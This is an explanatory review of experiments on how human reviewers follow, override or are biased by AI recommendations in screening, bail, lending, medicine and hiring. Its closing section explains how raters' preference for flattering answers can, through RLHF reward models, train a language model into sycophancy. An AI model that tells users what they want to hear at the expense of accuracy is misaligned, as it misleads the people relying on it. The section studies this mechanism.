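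This works only if the tool assesses the reviewer's criteria and is as accurate as she thinks. A tool that predicts very accurately who will stay longest in the job could still give her almost no information about payroll experience. If the tool is less accurate than she thinks, she has made a mistake about the tool, but she may still be committed to her criteria. A reviewer neglects a criterion when she could see that a case fails it and accepts the case anyway because the AI recommended it.

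### Moving towards the suggested answer

Anchoring means keeping a judgement too close to a value that came first. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on people who check AI output. In one experiment it cites, people anchored more strongly on the AI's answer when they had less time to decide. In an older study, the mistakes of people who corrected automatic labels followed more of a pattern than those of people who labelled text from scratch.

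This is a problem for institutions that check reviewers by seeing whether two of them agree. If both have seen the same label, they may agree because they made the same mistake. Averaging their scores won't help either, because if the label raises each recruiter's rating of B by 0.4, it raises the average by 0.4 too.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI recommendations change reviewers' verdicts in real screening work. MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures, was choosing among entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions on 48 entries. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a verdict from GPT-4, or a GPT-4 verdict with a written rationale.

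Evaluators who saw the AI's verdict were "19% more likely" to agree with it, especially when it was a rejection. The 19% probably refers to percentage points rather than a relative increase. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology company Okoone of what appears to be a later version of the study, gives agreement rates of about 75% with AI and 54% without. That is a gap of 21 points, or a relative increase of nearly 40%. But Okoone's figures are second-hand and may come from a different analysis.

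Lane and colleagues found that people screened better with either kind of AI help than alone, so following the AI was not generally a mistake. Compared with bare verdicts, rationales made people comply more without improving their decisions, and there were signs that they led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential. The result for rationales is worse in Okoone's summary, where bare verdicts brought evaluators closer to the decisions of four experts and adding explanations removed this improvement.

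### Explanations for facts and for opinions

The competition's rubric had objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts, and subjective ones, which depended on personal judgement. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on an objective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation about as often with a rationale as without one. On subjective criteria, they followed its recommendations to fail an entry 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

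One likely reason is that vague criteria need interpreting, and the AI's rationale can supply the interpretation. An evaluator can look for a budget if the rubric requires one, but to judge whether an idea is original, she first has to decide what counts as original, and she may take her answer from a fluent AI rationale. She may then sincerely believe that she applied the criterion, and a colleague would find it hard to prove that she didn't. This result suggests that people let the AI interpret their subjective criteria, but it doesn't show that they abandoned them.

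It is often sensible to change your mind after reading a good reason, because it may mention something you missed. The lack of any improvement in quality is evidence that this isn't why reviewers changed their minds here, though quality is hard to measure when the criteria are matters of opinion.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its advice were more likely to override it, particularly if the advice included a rationale. Looking closely may have helped them find errors. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluators may instead have already disagreed and been looking for material to justify the override.

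People can also agree with an AI's verdict while applying different criteria. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve's own account of screening with AI, people thought at least one of the AI's reasons was wrong in 53% of the cases where both they and the AI failed an entry. They most often rejected reasons about how well an idea fitted the challenge and how it used technology. Counting only matching verdicts would record all these cases as agreement, although in many of them the reviewer was evidently judging independently.

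### How much evidence is enough

In the earlier version of the paper, Lane and colleagues also report that evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The evaluators may have started demanding more from an entry before passing it, or they may only have copied the AI's rejections. Benk and Miller measured the acceptance threshold from signal detection theory, which is meant to capture a change in demands.

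The 290 participants, all based in Britain, saw sets of 16 words from puzzles with deliberate false leads and judged whether a particular theme was present. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Some had no help from AI. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time, either alone or with extra material. In the *hypothesis-driven* design, people could use the AI to explore the evidence and its uncertainties, but it did not recommend an answer.

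People without AI had an estimated threshold of 1.16, which means that they were very reluctant to say a theme was present. The other groups differed from them as follows:

| Help from the AI | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

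Recommendations thus led people to accept a theme on weaker evidence, most of all when the recommendations included an explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, the ability to tell real themes from false ones.

Accuracy can hide such a shift because a lower threshold produces more of one kind of error and fewer of the other. For illustration, take someone with a sensitivity of 1 who judges 100 puzzles with the theme and 100 without it:

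| Threshold | Themes found | Themes missed | False themes accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (no AI) | 25 | 75 | 5 | 60% |
| 0.97 (recommendation) | 32 | 68 | 7 | 62.5% |

With AI recommendations, the reviewer reports a theme 39 times instead of 30, but her accuracy hardly changes. An institution that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the recommendations had no effect on her.

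Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias". In this example, however, it helps slightly, because people without AI were far from a neutral threshold of zero and the recommendations moved them towards it. Whether that is good depends on which kind of error does more harm.

It is also unclear whether people's standards of evidence changed. If the AI reported themes more often than these cautious people did, anyone who sometimes copied its answers would report more themes. Their measured threshold would fall even if they judged the words as before. Comparing the puzzles where the AI said yes with those where it said no would help to separate copying from a real change in standards.

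In this experiment, the evidence that recommendations lower thresholds is stronger than the evidence that the hypothesis-driven design prevents this. The estimate for the design differs by only 0.10 from the estimate for a plain recommendation, and each has a standard error of 0.06. People using the design also spent 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, so the extra time may account for some of its effect.

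Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not have a different threshold, and they conclude that experts are just as susceptible. These people were members of the public, so the finding may not apply to professionals. The participants also had no criteria of their own to neglect. They were answering a question with a right answer, and the adviser was right more often than not, so relying on it was reasonable.

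### Giving risk more weight

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment in which people weighed their goals differently after seeing an algorithm's estimate of risk. The algorithm gave only a percentage, so people had no recommended decision to copy.

American courts use such scores when deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial. A judge has to weigh the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime against the defendant's liberty and the harm that detention does. Supporters of the scores generally assume that they improve the judge's estimate of the risk and leave the weighing to her.

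Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't test that assumption. Say a judge thinks a defendant has a 40% risk and would release him. If a score of 60% persuades her that he is more dangerous, she may detain him without having changed her view of how much danger justifies jail. But if the score matches her estimate of 40% and she now detains him, risk has come to matter more to her. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed sentence in imaginary cases. A risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one, but the design could not show whether it had changed their estimates of risk or how much risk mattered to them.

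Green and Chen separated risk estimates from decisions by giving the two tasks to different people. Their 2,140 participants were members of the American public, recruited online. About half assessed defendants, and the rest assessed applications for government home improvement loans, where the risk of default must be weighed against the goal of helping people on low incomes. In each setting, a quarter of the participants estimated the risk that each person posed, and three quarters decided whether to detain or release the defendant, or whether to approve or reject the loan. Some people in each group saw the algorithm's score.

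The researchers then took the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that decision-makers perceived, using estimates made with the score for decisions made with the score, and likewise for those made without it. They could have asked everyone for both an estimate and a decision, but a question about risk might itself have made people think more about risk. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

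log-odds of a negative decision = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × (perceived risk × score shown)

"Score shown" is 1 for people who saw the algorithm's score and 0 for everyone else. If the score only improves estimates, c and d should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk will decide the same way with or without it. A positive c means the score makes people more cautious at every level of risk, and a positive d means it makes them react more strongly as risk rises.

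The risk scores made people's estimates more accurate, but they also changed how people weighed risk against other considerations. People became more sensitive to increases in risk when judging defendants, and more cautious at every level of risk when judging loan applicants. Green and Chen simulated decisions on more than 4,000 defendants and loan applicants to separate the effect of this change from the effect of better estimates. The change in weighing increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced government lending by 8.3%.

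The result for loans is more convincing than the one for defendants, which could also come from a change in how much people disagreed. Without a score, two people may estimate a defendant's risk very differently, so the average is a poor guide to what either believes, and decisions will seem to depend only loosely on risk. Seeing the same score will probably bring their estimates closer together, so decisions would appear to follow risk more closely even if everyone weighed it as before. Closer agreement would not easily explain why people became more reluctant to lend at every level of risk.

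The participants were not judges or loan officers. Green and Chen note that studies have found that judges have biases like the public's, and that lay people in very similar experiments used risk scores much as judges do in practice. But the effect could well be larger or smaller for people who make such decisions every day.

Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that AI advice can pull people away from their criteria. Participants had read about the considerations on both sides, but a score that addressed only one of them led participants to give that one more weight. Believing the score was accurate doesn't explain this, because an accurate risk estimate is no reason to care less about liberty. But nobody had told participants how much weight to give each consideration, so the experiment shows that their weights changed but not whether either set was right.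 According to Government Technology, a trade publication, participants did not seem to realise that their thinking had shifted.

### Doctors who trusted a wrong label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice from their patients' outcomes that an AI system was wrong. Doctors recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw only this label, chose whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards, the doctor rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each type of patient.

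The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it didn't work at all.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
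| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The label made doctors' decisions worse in the first experiment. On average, doctors withheld the drug from 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, although it would have raised each one's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%.

It is less clear that the doctors should have noticed the labels were wrong. A typical doctor in that experiment treated about 27 patients of one type and 17 of the other. With so few patients, the two recovery rates would differ by ten percentage points or more about half the time, even though the drug worked equally well for both types. A doctor who began by trusting the label would have seen little to change her mind. She also treated fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, so she had less evidence about how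 the drug affected them.

In the second experiment, the doctors had better evidence that the drug was useless, since patients recovered just as often without it, but they still rated it as moderately effective. People commonly overrate useless treatments for illnesses that usually clear up on their own, and no group of doctors worked without labels, so only the difference of about 20 points between the two types of patient can be attributed to the AI. Even that difference may have little to do with AI, because the same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without saying that the labels came from an AI.

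These results show that the doctors relied on a source they believed to be accurate. They were presumably trying to treat the patients who would benefit, and the label misled them about who those patients were. Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants whether anyone had tested the system, and they think participants probably assumed that someone had. In practice, doctors usually have good reason to follow a validated classification, and a doctor who abandoned it after a few surprising patients would often do harm.

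In the first experiment, the doctors also rated the system's reliability and answered a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Neither their ratings nor their attitudes had a significant effect on how they used the labels. But an experiment with 105 people could miss a modest effect, and a much larger study of a different task did find a link with attitudes.

### Effort, bonuses and attitudes to AI

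In that study, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a report, a suggested figure for a given year and type of emission, and rules for what counted as a correct figure. For example, the figure had to cover the whole company and could not be a percentage. Each person checked ten tables. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control which ones were wrong.

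The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

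Having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. As in the word puzzles, the mix of errors changed while accuracy stayed similar. People accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. If a hospital makes its recruiter write a justification only when she disagrees with the tool, she may also reject fewer suggestions, though writing a justification could make her think harder than typing a number does. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct them, so that nobody can save effort by agreeing.

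The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or because people were already doing their best at a hard task. People who saw the AI get its first three suggestions wrong were also about as likely as others to accept its later ones. This is some evidence against a lasting first impression of an AI's reliability, at least over ten tables.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. About 44% of participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical of them accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better because of another trait, such as carefulness. The test also favoured sceptics, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the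 AI had been wrong only one time in twenty, they would have had few errors to catch and many more correct figures to reject by mistake.

The kinds of error that people missed are more relevant to stated criteria. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission. They caught only 31% of figures that appeared in the right place but broke one of the rules.

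People may have neglected the rules on the screen because an AI had offered an answer, or they may have read the rules and not understood them. On one table the AI's suggestion was correct but only 21% of people accepted it, so most people did not simply defer to the AI on that table. Recognising that the suggestion was correct required knowledge of how companies account for the electricity they buy. To measure how much the suggestions contributed, the researchers would have needed another group to apply the same rules to the same tables without suggestions.

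## What reviewers follow when they override an AI

An override does not necessarily reflect independent judgement. A recruiter who interviews someone the tool labelled "low fit" may be applying her criteria, favouring a person she likes, or choosing more or less at random. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which criteria she stated before seeing the recommendation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, recorded this in an experiment with over a thousand professionals.

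### Twelve pairs of applicants

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, asked 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and had said how much of a small loan they would repay. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more.

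Before seeing any applicants, participants rated the importance of six characteristics: gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. For each characteristic they didn't call irrelevant, they also said which type of applicant they preferred. They then saw their answers in a table, with entries such as "Gender, high, male".

Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one applicant from each pair. About a third had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants with an AI which kind it was, and showed them its priorities in the same format as their own.

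Participants followed the AI's advice only weakly. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally. Afterwards, the two groups rated their AIs as similarly fair, despite what the researchers had told them. People who said they had relied on the AI had not followed it significantly more than anyone else.

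| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done by the applicants HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

With or without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, although they would have earned more by following the AI's advice. A conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm's advice even when it would help.

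Participants had little reason to trust the AI, however. They received no feedback on whether its grades were right. The researchers had also trained it on the same 528 people participants were judging, without testing it on a separate group, so its advantage would probably shrink with new applicants.

### What participants said they wanted

The word "aversion" also suggests that participants preferred to follow something else, and it is hard to find out what. Without an AI, they tended to choose applicants who matched their stated preferences on nationality, age, income and interview score. But these preferences, together with the applicants' characteristics and similarity to the participant, explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. An equation that correctly gave one applicant in every pair a 60% chance of being chosen would explain as much.

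Some of the remaining 96% is probably inconsistency. Some may come from private rules, which wouldn't show up in an equation fitted to the whole group. Estimating weights for each person would help, but 12 choices are far too few for six characteristics. The task may also have left people indifferent, because someone's age or income is a poor guide to how fast they can add up.

On gender, 51% of participants said they preferred men, but without AI, participants overall chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. These figures alone don't show that anyone acted against a stated preference. The split was nearly even, participants rated gender the least important of the six characteristics, and 17% called it irrelevant. Anyone who gave it even low importance had to name a preferred gender, so some of the stated preferences may have been very weak.

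Comparing each participant's stated preference with their own choices is more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Without AI, a participant's stated gender preference had no detectable effect on whom they chose. A second analysis, which includes the groups with AI, found that people who said they preferred women chose women more often. Where people abandoned a stated preference for men, they judged less by gender than they had said they would, and an employer should be pleased about that.

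Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether AI changes how strongly people act on their preferences. A recommendation might displace those preferences, but the economist T. A. Khan has described a less obvious danger, that a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires a woman over a man only if she seems at least 2 points better, and the woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man work of quality 6. With an AI that measures quality perfectly, the manager sees a gap of 1 and hires the man. Without it, he has to guess, and if he guesses 8 for her and 5 for him, he hires her.

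Stated preferences predicted choices to about the same degree with no AI, the fair AI and the generic AI, so the experiment didn't show that AI advice displaced or sharpened reviewers' preferences. This is only mildly reassuring, because reviewers barely followed the advice and it had little chance to have either effect. A tool that reviewers trusted might still displace their preferences or sharpen them.

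The advice was weak, but it did change whom participants chose. Their tendency to favour women disappeared with the fair AI. According to the conference paper, it turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The longer account is less clear, and in one place describes only a reduction in the earlier bias, with a reversal among male participants. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians, while the fair AI did not remove German participants' bias against them.

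The study can't show whether stating preferences beforehand affects decisions, because every participant stated them. Testing this would require another group that reviewed the applicants without stating preferences first. Nobody asked participants to keep to their preferences, so they broke no commitment by departing from them.

The researchers also did not set out to measure feelings. Their closest measure was a final question about whether participants had tried to be rational or trusted their instinct. Answers averaged 2.5, the midpoint of the four-point scale, and did not predict how closely people followed the AI. Participants' reports of relying on the AI matched their behaviour poorly, so their answers to this question are weak evidence of whether feelings guided their overrides.

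### Whose criteria count

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment and had them repeat part of it while thinking aloud. These professionals generally saw their job as representing their employer and put the employer's interests before their own views of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one German banker. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy.

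Reviewers who defer to their employer may be very good at keeping to their employer's stated criteria. A hospital that gives its recruiter three criteria wants her to apply them even if she would have chosen others. But a reviewer who always defers to her employer is unlikely to stop discrimination that the employer profits from, and one purpose of human oversight under the AI Act is to prevent harm to fundamental rights.

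The interviews don't fully match the larger survey. The professionals in the experiment leaned slightly towards fairness, on average, when asked whether they had cared more about picking good performers or giving everyone a fair chance. It is easier to favor fairness on a questionnaire than when explaining a decision to a manager. The interviewees were also few and had volunteered.

One reviewer, an Italian banker, guessed from an applicant's German nationality that he probably had better pay and working conditions. A reviewer who reasons like this could truthfully say that nationality is not important to her and still use it to judge income.

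Interviewees thought they were better than AI at assessing individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. The experiment didn't support this, but it wasn't a fair test, because participants saw only an interview score and never met the applicant.

They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the team behind the study, calls for such guidelines and for regular monitoring of the resulting decisions. Guidelines would at least give an auditor something to compare overrides with.

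### When people copied a biased AI

Another experiment on hiring found almost the opposite. In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people in the United States screened applicants for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified.

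Participants who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose either both white applicants and one of the others, or one white applicant and both of the others. The table shows how likely they were to choose both white applicants.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One applicant from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Only the white applicants | 90% | 85% |
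| Only the non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

When the AI had a more moderate bias, participants favoured white applicants at a rate within about six percentage points of the AI's. Participants' beliefs about race and status, whether stated or revealed in a test of unconscious associations, were weak predictors of their choices. Their opinions of the AI mattered more, but even participants who thought its recommendations were poor changed their choices in some conditions.

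These people most likely copied the AI, while the European professionals hardly followed it, because the four serious applicants were equally good. A participant who compared them carefully would find no clear winner, so she could follow the AI without giving up any qualification she cared about. She also didn't have to follow it completely. If it recommended both white applicants, she could choose them along with one of the others, and the researchers would still count her choice as mostly white.

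The European participants had more to weigh against the AI's assessment. Their applicants differed in several characteristics, and the participants had just stated their preferences about each characteristic. They saw up to seven grades per applicant instead of a simple recommendation, and how much they earned depended on whom they chose. The researchers also warned the people with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Wilson and colleagues told their participants only that the study was about efficiency and whether AI and human judgments matched.

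The participants also differed. One study recruited professionals, and the other recruited members of the public, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't yet tell whether the warning, the payment or the stated preferences protected anybody from the AI.

The American result is strong evidence that a biased AI can pass its bias on through a human reviewer. It is weaker evidence that AI makes people abandon their criteria, because the job requirements rarely conflicted with the AI's recommendations. Recommending the unqualified applicant would have created a real conflict, but the AI never did so.

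### Agreeing with advice and being moved by it

People may follow an AI's advice when it matches their own views and override it when it doesn't. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) use the term *selective adherence* for following an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In one of their Dutch experiments, people were more inclined to follow advice that fitted stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

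A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this. It took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination by an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a study in which police officers followed AI advice when it matched their intuitive professional judgement.

Selective adherence is easy to confuse with the separate effects of a reviewer's own preference and the AI's recommendation. Suppose a recruiter chooses mostly at random, but her own preference raises an applicant's chances by five percentage points and a recommendation from the AI raises them by another five.

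| | Chance of being chosen without AI | With the AI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant she prefers | 55% | 60% |
| Applicant she doesn't prefer | 45% | 50% |

To show selective adherence, researchers have to compare reviewers with similar people who had no advice, and find that the AI's advice has a larger effect when it suits the reviewer. Acceptance rates alone don't show this, because a reviewer might accept 60% of the recommendations she likes and 50% of those she doesn't even if the advice moves her toward the recommendation by five percentage points in both cases.

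In their conference paper on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. The recruiter in the table would fit both conclusions, as well as the finding that preferences had a similar effect with and without AI.

The one sign of a more selective effect is that the generic AI, which favoured men, influenced male participants more than female ones. The longer account contradicts itself on nationality. One passage states that the AI's preference for Germans influenced Italians more, and another states that it influenced Germans more.

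The distinction affects what training a recruiter needs. If she gives the AI's advice the same weight every time, she needs to learn how accurate it is so she can decide how much weight to give it. If she trusts it only when it agrees with her, she needs to examine the recommendations she accepts as well as those she rejects, because an audit limited to overrides would miss the advice she accepted only because it matched her opinion.

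### What prompts an override

Even a reviewer with a good reason to distrust an AI may not know which of its answers are wrong. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl in which participants read short biographies and an AI predicted whether each one described a teacher or a professor. The AI highlighted the words behind its prediction. Some participants saw relevant words highlighted, such as "research" or "schools", while others saw gendered words, such as "he" and "she".

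People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when it highlighted gendered words, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than those prompted by relevant words.

The reviewers were following a sensible criterion, that gender shouldn't decide what job someone has. But a prediction made for a bad reason can still be correct. If an AI that relies partly on gender is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who reverses its predictions whenever she sees the word "she" may be wrong in most of those cases. Following the criterion means ignoring the AI's reason and reading the biography herself, not automatically choosing the other answer.

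Reviewers also respond to whether an AI is harsh or generous. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They varied whether the score was too high or too low and whether it was labelled as a person's or an AI's. They measured how far each expert's corrected mark was from an objective rating.

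When the score was too low, the remaining error was 22% larger if the experts believed the score came from an AI rather than a human. For example, an error of 5 points under a human label would be 6.1 points under an AI label. When the score was too high, the label made no significant difference.

This is unusually clear evidence that experts departed from the criteria. The student's work and the marking standard were the same under both labels, so an expert who marked only by the standard would have given the same mark each time.

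Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to experts seeing the harsh AI as more capable and more responsible. Perhaps people mistake severity for rigour. The evaluators at MIT Solve may have done the same, since they were especially likely to agree with GPT-4 when it rejected an entry. But experimenters can manipulate a label more easily than beliefs about an AI's ability, so this explanation is less secure than the effect.

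The reasons an AI gives may matter as much as its recommendation. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues' *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people in the United States and Britain filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the decision that best fit the person's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same decision for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision. For example, it might tell someone devoted to family to take a promotion over more time at home, because the extra money would help care for the children.

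When asked which adviser they would consult, people chose the last one 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more than the adviser that shared only their decision and 8 more than the one that agreed with them on everything. If they had only wanted confirmation, they would have preferred the adviser that agreed completely.

A recruiter might similarly accept a recommendation that goes against her criteria if the AI justifies it in terms of those criteria. The study didn't test this, because it measured whom people wanted to consult, not whether they took the advice. Some may have chosen a dissenting adviser to hear the other side. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and they could have been wrong in some cases. For example, a devoted parent may have wanted the promotion all along.

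People became more cautious when they imagined giving the AI more power. For a consultation, 12% rejected all three advisers, but 38% did so when the adviser would act on their behalf. For new tasks in general, they also shifted towards preferring the adviser that shared both their decision and their reasons.

### Overrides at work

Experiments can compare overrides with stated preferences, but they rarely show whether overrides help an organisation. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied whether they do in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using records from 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could hire whom they liked. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overrode the recommendations made worse hires, who left their jobs sooner.

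Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they had information the test lacked. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody randomly assigned managers to make more exceptions, and managers who make many may also be worse at keeping staff. They may also have been hiring for something other than how long people would stay, in which case they could have followed their own criteria well and still done badly by the firm's.

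Loan officers in a more recent field experiment did better. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the information systems researcher Tian Lu says that the algorithm they used was already very accurate and that following it was usually the right choice. The officers improved on it by correcting a fairly small number of mistakes, mostly when the factors behind a recommendation seemed to contradict one another or the case. Officers made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often.

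A simple example shows why both results are possible. Suppose an algorithm assesses 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right.

| Loan officer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides rarely | 50 | 35 | 15 | 920 |
| Overrides often | 300 | 60 | 240 | 720 |

An officer who frequently overrides the algorithm can correct more of its errors than anyone else and still have the worst overall accuracy. With yes-or-no decisions, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them fall on errors. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time, only about one in ten random overrides will fall on an error. A manager who remembers the 60 errors she caught could sincerely believe that she is improving accuracy a great deal.

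The experiment varied whether officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. According to Lu, seeing them made officers' overrides more selective and more effective, but not much more frequent. Officers wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

This result differs from that of the biography experiment, where the AI's reasons changed how often people overrode it but did not make them more accurate. The reasons in the two studies gave people different kinds of information. A gendered word is a sign that the AI may be biased in general, whereas a factor that doesn't fit the applicant's file is a sign that this particular recommendation may be wrong, and the officer can check it. Lu concludes that overrides helped when people based them on identifiable signals rather than intuition. The officers had not stated criteria beforehand,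 so this is evidence about good overrides and only indirect evidence about whether reviewers keep to their criteria.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), bankers at a large German savings bank revised an AI's investment advice. Their revisions changed what kind of advice customers received but did not lower its average quality. Customers followed the revised advice more closely than the AI's own, particularly for riskier investments, and did better financially as a result.

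Customers followed the advice just as closely when the researchers described it as the work of a banker alone, which suggests that the combination of human and machine wasn't what impressed them. A further online experiment indicated that a banker's involvement mainly increased emotional trust. Feelings therefore affected how customers responded to the AI's advice, but this evidence doesn't show whether feelings also affected what the bankers decided to change.

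## How raters of language-model answers apply written guidelines

People who rate language-model answers often have written guidelines, which may tell them to prefer answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Developers train models on these ratings. If raters prefer confident or flattering answers instead, the model can become more confident or more flattering, which can affect everyone who later uses it.

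### From ratings to a model's habits

Developers usually use human ratings to train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same question or score answers one at a time. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, which can score far more answers than people could.

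Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry equation, which turns choices between answers into a score, r, for each answer:

probability that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters who are supposed to ignore flattery choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The equation then gives the flattering answer a score about 0.2 higher. In a common mathematical description of training, a score advantage of d multiplies the odds of the model giving that answer by e^(βd), where β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. If β is 10, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that flattered people half the time before training would do so 88% of the time afterward.

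*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes how it can result from raters' bias towards whichever side the user seems to be on. The paper also gives a counterexample in which biased ratings don't make the model more sycophantic, because the reward model reproduces the ratings imperfectly. A rater's departure from the guidelines can therefore become a trait of the model, but it doesn't always.

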